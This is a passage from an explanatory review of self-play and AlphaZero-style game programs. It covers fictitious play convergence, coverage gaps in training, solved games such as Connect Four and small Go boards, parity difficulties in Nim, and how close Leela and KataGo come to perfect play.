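|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy trained by Q-learning in self-play did best against both ordinary opponents, but it never scored against its challenger because Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. An optimal policy would have broken even with any challenger. The minimax-Q policies did worse than that, and Littman took this as a sign that a million steps had not been enough for them to converge.

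### Cycling and averaging

Simultaneous moves also cause trouble for naive self-play, in which each new version learns to beat the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, the versions go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but none is harder to exploit. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain that naive self-play implicitly assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

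Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this problem. Each player chooses the best reply to all the opponent's past choices instead of just the latest one. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behaviour converges to optimal play.

Suppose both players open with rock, and each switches only when another choice would have scored strictly better against the opponent's past choices. They then choose paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. Their play never settles, and anyone who knew the pattern could win every round. But the shares of the three choices approach one third each. A player who chose at random using the shares from the first 136 rounds would lose at most 0.07 points per round on average. With the shares from about 15,000 rounds, that limit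 falls to 0.007. So the guarantee applies to the average of all the versions, and the latest version can remain fully exploitable.

In this example, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten choices per player where the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that convergence is even slower in some games, including one with only 76 choices per player where the same reduction takes about a hundred million times as many rounds.

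### What remains in a turn-based game

Perfect play in Go needs no randomness, which removes that difficulty. Naive self-play also can't cycle forever in such a game if each new version is a best reply to the last from every position, not just from the start. The first new version plays perfectly wherever at most one move remains. The second is a best reply to the first, so it plays perfectly wherever at most two moves remain. Each later version extends perfect play at least one move further back from the end. In the heap game with seven stones, seven versions are enough.

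The argument fails if each version learns only about the positions that come up against the previous version. Suppose White can attack on the left or on the right, and Black has a winning defence to each. Black learns the defence on the left, so White switches to the right, and Black learns that defence too. If Black's moves were stored in a table, the defence on the left would still be there, but in a neural network, learning the second defence can damage the first. White can then go back to attacking on the left, and the cycle can continue.

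Self-play can also stall without cycling. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that this can happen even in transitive games, because of local optima or because the network can't express a better policy.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's training is an approximate form of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between calculating the values of the current policy and changing the policy to choose whatever looks best according to those values. With exact values for every state of a Markov decision process, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last one in every state, and the method reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. The argument about working back from the end also applies to policy iteration in a turn-based game that always ends.

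AlphaZero repeats the following steps:

1. It plays games against itself from the starting position, running a tree search before every move. In the opening it chooses moves at random in proportion to their visits, and later it plays the most visited move. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves.
2. For every position in a game, it records the share of visits that each move received, $\pi(a)$, and the final result, $z$.
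3. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the network's value estimate $v$. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the search's shares $\pi$. The third penalizes large weights. If training works, the network's move probabilities for a position come to resemble those that previously took a whole search to produce, and the next search starts from them.

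Each part of this loop has a guarantee only in an idealised form.

| Part of the loop | When it provably works | What AlphaZero does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Search improves the policy | The values it uses are accurate enough | Uses estimates with unknown errors |
| The network imitates the search | A table stores the result for every position | Fits a network to the positions in recent games |
| Results train the values | Unlimited games from every position under one policy | Gets one noisy result per game while the policy keeps changing |

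Even with a table, the combination of these parts is hard to analyse. In a simple version, the program learns from the results of whole episodes and always takes the action that looks best. The standard textbook describes the convergence of this version as one of the most fundamental open questions in reinforcement learning. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) proved that a version of this method converges to the optimal values if the program also looks far enough ahead. After each episode, the program in this proof updates only the states that it visited, as AlphaZero does.

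Their theorem covers a single decision-maker with a discount factor γ below 1. If the program looks $H$ steps ahead and adds up the costs of the next $m$ steps of play, the condition is

$$\gamma^{H-1} + 2(1+\gamma^m)\,\frac{\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1$$

With γ = 0.9, $H$ must be at least 30, and with γ = 0.99 it must be at least 529. The lookahead must also be exact and cover every possible continuation. Very few games of Go last 529 moves, so a program that met this condition would nearly always search to the end of the game and have little need for learning. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the theorem doesn't show that AlphaZero's much shallower search is inadequate. When linear features replace the table, Winnicki and Srikant prove only that the error ends up below a limit that depends on how well the features can express the values.

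The theorem also requires that an episode can start from any state. AlphaZero starts every training game from the same position.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Two copies of a program tend to overlook the same moves. If neither copy plays a certain move, the positions that follow it don't occur, so the program can't use game results to correct its estimates for them. Minimax-Q has the same weakness. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman acknowledged that an uncooperative opponent could confine the learner to a small part of the game during training, and the learner might then play extremely poorly in a test.

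Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the effect in games whose true values are known. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where it soon got the best possible results against a perfect opponent. But when they checked its value estimates in every legal position, they found that in about 4% of them the network predicted a near-certain loss when the position was won, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. The extreme errors disappeared when the researchers started the training games from random positions, which is good evidence that lack of coverage caused them.

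In larger games, the researchers looked for bad estimates by making the program play the move it rated lowest. In 100,000 games of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, they found 10,241 endgame positions where the squared error was above 1. In Connect Four they found 52,768. The squared errors in these positions averaged 2.63 and 2.36, whereas a network that always predicted a draw would never have one above 1. Because the positions were selected for their large errors, the averages are a poor guide to typical positions, but the number of positions shows that a program can play well and still misjudge many of them.

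### When the policy and the value estimate disagree

Grupen and colleagues also found positions where the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. The training formula allows this because it has separate terms for the policy and the value, and no term that requires them to agree. Search can hide the disagreement by finding a good move anyway.

To measure the mismatch, they converted the values of the positions after each move into probabilities and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaZero's policy and these probabilities. The divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely, was 1.41 on the difficult positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 0.975 on those in Connect Four.

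These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. The conversion gives a winning move only about 7.4 times the probability of a losing one. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, a network with perfect values that always chose the winning move would still have a mismatch score of 0.59. This may also explain why training from random positions improved the value estimates but made the measured mismatch worse. The individual contradictions are real, but the average score doesn't show how common they are.

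As a remedy, the researchers sometimes chose training moves by the value estimates instead of the search. For each position, they also added the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose estimate differed most from the original's. On the difficult positions, these changes cut the average squared error to 1.20 in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 1.29 in Connect Four, and the mismatch to 0.327 and 0.425 respectively. Many large errors therefore remained, even in these small games.

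### Starting games from other positions

A more direct way to improve coverage is to vary where the training games start. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduces Go-Exploit, a program that keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches. It starts some games from the usual position and others from a random position in the archive. Playing more random moves would also bring in new positions, but the results would then reflect weaker play.

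Four versions of Go-Exploit played against AlphaZero. In 9-by-9 Go, they won 75–80% of their games a third of the way through training and 64–67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 59–64% at the end.

Go-Exploit's value estimates were also better. In test games of 9-by-9 Go, the average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the Go-Exploit versions. The test games all began from the empty board, like AlphaZero's training games, so Go-Exploit's training helped even with ordinary positions. But its shorter games gave it about twice as many results to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of covering a wider range of positions. The errors also measure how well each program predicts the results of its own play, which can differ from the results of perfect play.

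Choosing archived positions at random becomes less useful as the program improves, because it already handles most of them well. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead favoured positions where the program's estimates had differed most from the eventual result. They started with a strong 9-by-9 Go program that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. Further training with their method raised this to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%. The program evidently still had correctable mistakes that ordinary self-play was no longer fixing.

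KataGo already varies its training games by choosing some opening moves at random and occasionally branching off to a different move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that starts half its games after up to eight random moves. It starts most of the others from archived positions, often with a plausible move it hasn't tried before.

These methods make programs stronger, but none of the tests measured exploitability. The archived positions also come from the program's own games and searches, so they can leave out whole types of position that the program never considers. Much weaker programs have beaten KataGo by steering games into such positions.

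## How close does learned play come where perfect play is known?

For some games, a computer can work out the best moves exactly, so researchers can check each move a trained program makes instead of judging it by which opponents it beats. In these tests the programs often play well, but they make mistakes in games small enough for an ordinary computer to solve.

### What counts as a solution

An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this value against any opponent. A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach.

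Chomp has an ultra-weak solution. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, and each choice removes that square along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. If the second player could always win, they would have a winning reply even when the first player opened by removing only the bottom-right square. But that reply would also have removed the corner square if played first, so the first player could have opened with it and reached the same position. The first player can therefore always win on a board with more than one square, but the argument doesn't show which moves to play.

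A weak solution provides the moves, but it may fail to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the example of a strategy that guarantees a draw but misses a win after the opponent blunders. Such a strategy has zero exploitability from the starting position, although it doesn't play perfectly everywhere. Takizawa proposes a compromise, the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise when one player follows the recommended moves and the other plays any moves. The final version of the paper, from November 2026, includes such a solution for Othello on a 6-by-6 board. In Connect Four, the same idea cuts the number of positions to cover by a factor of about 9,000.

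### Working backwards and searching forwards

The most thorough way to solve a game is the backward induction described earlier, which starts from finished positions. Using it on the last phase of a game produces an endgame table. Chess has such tables for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts programs that look up the answer in these tables with ordinary chess programs, which find strong moves but usually can't guarantee that they are correct. Plaat notes that perfect endgame play sometimes looks highly artificial.

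Connect Four is small enough for a table of the whole game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988, but a complete look-up table seemed infeasible until Böck (2025) produced one in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. Böck's program generated all the positions possible after each number of discs, then worked back from the full board, marking each position as won, drawn or lost. This took 47 hours on a single processor core, and the table fills 89.6 gigabytes. The first player can win by starting in the centre, but against the best defence the win comes only with the 41st of 42 discs.

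Larger games need a forward search, which can skip most positions. A proof that Black wins needs only one winning move at each of Black's turns, but it must cover every legal reply by White. A game with ten legal moves per turn and twenty turns has $10^{20}$ lines of play, but under ideal conditions a proof needs only around $10^{10}$ of them. This reduction depends on trying the right moves first, so a solver can use a strong but fallible program to choose which moves to try first.

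Checkers required both methods. It has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, and according to *Checkers is solved* (2007), dozens of computers worked on the proof almost continuously from 1989. Jonathan Schaeffer's team built a table of all positions with up to ten pieces, 39 trillion according to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*. A forward search then connected the opening to the table. The game is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa (2023) announced the same result for standard 8-by-8 Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions, in *Othello is Solved*.

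*Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports the result of perfect play for all 15,765,750 possible layouts of the small game Collapsi. The calculation took 92 minutes.

### Solved Go boards

The largest solved Go boards have about 30 intersections, compared with 361 on the full board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solves 24 small boards under the rule that forbids recreating any earlier position. With perfect play, Black captures everything on the 5-by-5 board and wins by 25 points, but wins by only 4 on the 5-by-6 board.

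Establishing a winning margin smaller than the whole board takes two proofs. On the 5-by-6 board, one proof shows that Black wins when White receives 3.5 points of komi, and the other shows that White wins with 4.5. The first took 3.9 hours on a machine running 192 threads, and the second took 14.8 hours.

Superko makes solving much harder because a solver normally saves its results and reuses them whenever it reaches the same position by another route. Under superko, a saved winning move may be illegal on the new route because it would recreate a position that occurred earlier on that route. Kharma and Schintke found that a saved proof usually remains valid unless the winner needs to recreate one of those earlier positions. If only the loser's moves become illegal, the proof still works because the loser has fewer options. On the 3-by-7 board, reusing proofs this way cut the work by a factor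 of about 6,000.

The rules can also change the result of perfect play. An earlier solver, MIGOS, had found that Black wins the 4-by-7 board by all 28 points under a simpler ko rule with special treatment of repetition, but under superko Black wins by only 12. Kharma and Schintke replayed the earlier solution and found that White has a better reply after move 25. That reply leads to a ko where superko forbids Black's recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, so White's group survives.

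The work needed to solve a board grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added. At that rate, 6-by-6 would take at least about 50 days on the same machine. If the trend continued to 19-by-19, solving the full board would take between $10^{110}$ and $10^{165}$ times as much work as 5-by-6. An extrapolation that long is only a rough guide, but no plausible increase in computer speed would make the full board solvable without a completely different method.

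### Robson's theorem

People sometimes cite a 1983 theorem by the computer scientist J. M. Robson as a reason why nobody can solve Go. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position on an $n$-by-$n$ board, under the simple ko rule, is EXPTIME-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve it for all positions on all boards in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{10}$.

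Robson's theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it has no consequences for 19-by-19 alone. A single board has finitely many positions, so a finite table could hold all the answers, and looking one up would take a fixed amount of time. The theorem doesn't rule out a short, simple rule for perfect play on that one board. It also covers artificial positions designed to be as hard as possible, whereas a weak solution only needs to handle positions that can arise from the empty board when one side follows that solution. The case against solving 19-by-19 Go rests instead on the size of the calculation.

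### What a proof adds to test games

If a program wins 1,000 test games in a row, we can be 95% confident that its chance of failing to win another game against the same kind of opponent is below about 0.3%. More games would lower that limit but never bring it to zero, and the figure doesn't apply to an opponent who plays differently. A proof covers every legal reply, including those no opponent has tried.

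*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes game-playing networks whose weights people constructed by hand instead of training. At six levels of difficulty, a computer checked the network's play in every position. For two games that nobody has solved on standard boards, the evidence is only statistical.

A computer proof depends on the solver having no bugs. Kharma and Schintke compared theirs with simpler solvers about 78,000 times and found no mismatch. They also deliberately made it accept a wrong result 90,883 times, and only one of these faults changed the final answer. This is much stronger support than any winning record, although the 4-by-7 board shows that a correct proof applies only to the exact rules it assumes.

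### AlphaZero-style play in Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. They trained each player three times from different random starting weights and had the trained versions play 60 games against themselves. They also tested the players on positions reached by random moves.

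They then trained a second version through self-play in the same way, but also rewarded its policy network for choosing the solver's moves.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9×10 | Chomp, 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only: games without an error | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Self-play only: moves matching the solver | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Self-play only: random positions matched | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
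| With solver's help: games without an error | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| With solver's help: moves matching the solver | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| With solver's help: random positions matched | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four scores count a move that delays a certain win as an error, because the solver gives a higher score to a quicker win and to a slower loss. Kong and colleagues list the moves of one game by the self-play version, in which 8 of the 39 moves differ from the solver's choices. Judging by the solver's scores, three of these affected only the length of the game, with one delaying a win and two hastening a loss. The other five changed the result that perfect play would give, starting with the opening move, which was near the edge instead of in the centre and turned a win into a loss. If only moves that change the result count as errors, the match rate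 in this game rises from 79% to 87%.

The 78.5% therefore probably understates how often the player kept the value of its position, and a game could count as imperfect just because a win took too long. But the player also made real mistakes. The first mismatch came, on average, within the first two moves, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the correct opening.

The scores are easier to interpret in Chomp. They cover only moves from won positions, and how long the win takes doesn't matter, so every mismatch with the solver gives away a win. On both rectangular boards, the self-play version gave away the win on the first move in all 60 games. It played reliably only near the end, when few squares were left.

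On square boards, by contrast, the learned player matched the solver throughout the 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 games that Kong and colleagues list. Square Chomp has an easy winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. After that, whenever the opponent removes squares from one, the first player removes the same number from the other. The learned player did this in the listed games. Rectangular boards lack this symmetry, and when one row or column was added, the player that had seemed perfect made mistakes immediately.

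Some of the self-play results were misleading as training data. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play, that player won because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaZero trains its value network on the final results, so the network would learn to treat those lost positions as won.

The success with solver labels on the 10-by-11 board suggests that the network could play much better than self-play had taught it to. Even there, it chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 random positions. It could win from the start every time it played itself and still play other positions wrongly.

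These experiments were small. Each Connect Four run used 14,000 games of self-play and each Chomp run 7,000, whereas AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess. A Connect Four player that often misses the centre opening is probably not superhuman, although the paper presents the results as a gap between superhuman and perfect play. More training might well remove many of the mistakes. The experiments still show that self-play can improve a program while leaving it far from perfect, even in a game with a complete solution.

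### Nim and the difficulty of parity

Some games seem hard for neural networks for a more specific reason. Zhou and Riis (2022) studied Nim in *Impartial Games*. Nim extends the stone-taking game to several heaps. On each turn, a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. It has had a complete and simple solution since 1901.

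To find the best move, write the size of each heap as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, using each at most once. Zhou and Riis examined a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The player to move will lose against perfect play if every column total is even, and can win if any total is odd. Here the totals for eights, twos and ones are odd. The only heap containing an eight is the heap of 9, so the player has to reduce that one. Changing its entries in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from that heap.

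The rule works because any move from a position with even totals changes at least one entry in a single row, which makes some total odd. The other player can always make the totals even again by taking counters from a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The empty table has even totals, so the player who keeps making them even eventually takes the last counter.

Neural networks often have trouble learning parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Changing any one entry in a column of 0s and 1s reverses the parity of its total, so if one entry is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the others give no clue to the answer. Rough patterns therefore predict parity no better than chance. In Go, a network can start with rough patterns and refine them, because someone who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess at who is ahead.

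Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. In the position above, its policy network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which is a losing move. The value network correctly rated the position after that move as almost certainly lost. But Zhou and Riis's figures imply that the search visited the winning move only once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. Only 2,880 arrangements of counters can arise from this position, so a small table would have solved it at once.

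The results got worse with more heaps. With five heaps, the value network correctly classified about 90% of positions as won or lost. With six heaps it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven it did barely better than guessing. The standard seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, and more than four million simulations failed to find any of them.

To find out whether self-play or the network caused the problem, Zhou and Riis repeated the five-heap experiment with tables in place of the neural networks. The policy table picked the right move about twice as often as the policy network had. The value table was no better than the value network, however, so this evidence against networks applies mainly to choosing moves. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a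 time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training.

Both tests support the parity explanation, but the second is less convincing because the new game is much easier in every respect, not just in avoiding parity. Zhou and Riis also used only one fairly simple type of network, which had to read the heaps in order even though the order doesn't matter. They acknowledge that a network built around the game's symmetry might learn faster. Their results show a serious weakness in this kind of training, but they don't rule out that some AlphaZero-style program could master Nim.

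### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert, which finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach. The two correspond closely to weak and strong solutions.

They illustrate the difference with a Nim game with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, which leaves an even number of single counters. After that, each turn removes one counter and neither player has any decisions to make, so a program can become a champion by memorising one move. If it starts with the heap of two and an unfamiliar arrangement of the others, it must work out whether the number of single counters is odd or even, because if the number is odd, it should take only one counter from the heap of two.

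Being a champion is enough for a program that only ever plays from the normal start. But a champion must by definition succeed against any opponent, and ordinary match results can't establish that. Zhou and Riis measured progress by having the program play earlier versions of itself and calculating Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from wins and losses. These ratings rose during training even while the value network for seven heaps remained close to chance. They show that the program was getting better at beating its predecessors, which is much weaker than being a champion.

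### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tables

The mistakes described so far came from small research programs. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, has had far more training, and endgame tables provide an exact test of its play in simple positions.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested it on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, using positions where the choice of move could affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Slower wins counted as correct. These are the results for the stronger of two networks on the four-piece endgames:

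| Pieces, besides the two kings | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

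Overall, the network alone made a mistake in about one position in 430. A search with 400 simulations cut the rate to about one in 29,000 and removed every mistake in the three-piece endgames.

This is very close to perfect play, and much closer than the Connect Four and Chomp players came. The remaining mistakes were more common in some kinds of position than in others. In queen against rook, for example, the program with search went wrong only when the win, or the loss that a bad move would allow, was many moves away. The network alone also tended to make more mistakes in rare types of position. Only 3.4% of queen against rook positions are draws, and it chose wrongly in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the won positions.

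More search usually helped, though not always at first. In one position with a pawn on each side, the network alone ranked the winning move first, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations the program switched to a move that only drew. It settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the program needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

A program could also pass this test in every position and still fail to win, by keeping a winning position without making progress towards checkmate until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. That rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues left this possibility for later work.

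Learned play has larger weaknesses in harder endgames. Haque's (2021) thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the tests to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises this research as finding that some five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

No tables exist for positions with more pieces, but a forced checkmate still proves that a position is won. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which Leela failed to find the forced mate after examining 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move and still put its chance of winning at about 6%. Zhou and Riis give an example from a real game, where Leela missed a mate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. These examples show that a very strong program can misjudge a won position even after examining millions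 of others. However, both were chosen because they are unusual, so they don't show how often such failures happen, and newer versions of Leela may well solve them.

Without an exact solution, even specialists can overestimate how well a program plays. Before John Romein and Henri Bal solved the board game awari in 2002, people had assumed that its two best programs were almost perfect. According to Husna and Müller, a comparison with the solution showed that one program had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and the other only 87%.

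## How far are the strongest Go programs from perfect play?

After Romein and Bal solved awari, people could check its best programs move by move. Nobody can do that for full games of Go, because the value of the empty 19-by-19 board at standard komi is unknown. Outside a few special positions, we have to infer from the programs' results how close they are to perfect play, and most results fit more than one answer.

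### Endgames with exact answers

Late in a game of Go, the board often divides into small fights that don't affect each other. A solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the answers, sometimes with more than sixty moves still to play. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test a 2023 version of KataGo on 22 composed endgames in which White, to move, can win by half a point.

KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of these puzzles without any search, and in 74% with 100 visits (positions examined before moving). The success rate rose with more search at first, then started to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo was spending almost all its search on a losing move after 25,600 visits. It also played against the solver from a set of easier endgames, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of them.

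KataGo therefore doesn't play perfectly in every position. But the puzzles were composed to be hard, and an opponent may be unable to bring them about from an empty board. We can't infer from them how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary games.

### Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a later match, attributes the loss to Lee's 78th move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo's calculations had not included the move, and the program replied with a series of crude mistakes and eventually resigned.

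The loss alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo made a mistake, because it played Black, and Black may lose even with perfect play at the komi they used. Lee lost games with both colours, so he must have made a mistake in at least one of them.

AlphaGo almost certainly did make a mistake, though. Even a player as strong as Lee is unlikely to play a whole game without a mistake that changes the result, and after any such mistake AlphaGo would have had a winning position. The evidence for this comes from what we know about human play and from experts' assessments of AlphaGo's moves, not from the final result.

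### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, beat KataGo 2–1. Unlike Lee, he had a two-stone handicap as Black, and White received only half a point of komi. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap.

KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. It had 20 seconds for each move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. His two stones gave him an opening lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put the lead at about 17 points.

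Few people expected this to be enough. In training against AI, Shin had never won with two stones and felt he had a chance only with three. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who estimated that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals with a two-stone handicap.

KataGo won the first game after an unusual third move that, Shin said, ruined his preparation. He played cautiously and his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a small mistake, which KataGo exploited at once. He then had to attack a large white group, failed to capture it and resigned.

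In the second game, Shin chose a long standard sequence that filled one corner and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse thought Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis. Shin came under so much pressure in the middle game that he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. In the third game, he avoided big fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points.

If the handicap position is won for Black, Shin's loss shows that he made a mistake, but his two wins don't show that KataGo did, because even a perfect player could have lost all three games as White. Nobody has proved that the position is won for Black, but a lead of around 18 points makes it hard to doubt. If Shin was right that he was losing at some point in the second game, KataGo must have made a mistake after that.

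The scores contain a little more information. Suppose we count how many points each mistake costs compared with the best move. Then

$$\text{final margin} = \text{opening lead} - \text{Shin's losses} + \text{KataGo's losses}$$

With an opening lead of 18.5 points, Shin lost 14 more points than KataGo in the second game and 7 more in the third. In the third game, Shin might have lost 7 points and KataGo none, or Shin 27 and KataGo 20. The match measures only the gap between the two players, so either could be far from perfect play.

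Even that gap is uncertain after three games. If Shin had only the 10% chance per game that Morse's figure for FineArt implies, he would win at least two of three games about 3% of the time. So he probably did better than professionals usually do against FineArt, but their games against it are casual and allow only a minute per move.

KataGo's settings may also have helped Shin. KataGo has a handicap mode, which Morse said came from training games in which one side searched more than the other. The mode favours aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. Morse believed that the organisers had turned some of these features down for the match. Losing only 7 points in the third game would suggest, he said, that Shin could keep an ordinary game without komi close, but Morse did not believe he could. The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year, possibly with stronger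 settings.

### Newer programs still beat older ones

A perfect player never loses more games than it wins over pairs of games with the colours swapped, so a program that does must be making mistakes, even if nobody can tell which moves are wrong.

KataGo's networks keep failing this test against their successors. According to KataGo's project page, the 2019–20 training run ended more than 700 Elo above the previous year's, and a 700 Elo gap means winning about 98% of games. On 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's last game, the developers released the first official version that supports transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. KataGo's training site describes the new networks as stronger than all the earlier ones. In September the developers suspected that training problems were still holding the new networks back.

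The strongest network doesn't yet have a successor that could beat it. But the training site estimates that each doubling of speed adds about 150–250 Elo, which corresponds to winning 70–81% of games against the slower version. If this holds for the strongest network, it would lose most of its games to a copy of itself with twice as much search, so it isn't perfect either.

Elo ratings don't measure how far a program is from perfect play. The two KataGo networks that Husna and Müller tested had ratings of about 13,489 and 7,098, but only the difference between them is meaningful. The ratings come entirely from games between KataGo networks, and nobody knows what rating perfect play would have on that scale.

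In a smaller game, perfect play can be placed on the rating scale. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The boards ranged from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. A program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones set its rating to zero.

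On every board, the best network's rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off near zero. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, so search could partly replace training. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similarly regular improvement in Connect Four and Pentago.

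In Hex, playing strength rose steadily with little sign that perfect play was near, so steady progress in Go doesn't show how close programs are to perfect play. If KataGo stopped improving, that wouldn't prove it was perfect either, because each of Jones's Hex networks levelled off during training, many of them well below perfect play.

Even the best Hex networks may not be perfect. In this version of Hex the first player can always win, so to match MoHex a network only has to win when it moves first. A different opponent might have found a mistake that MoHex didn't.

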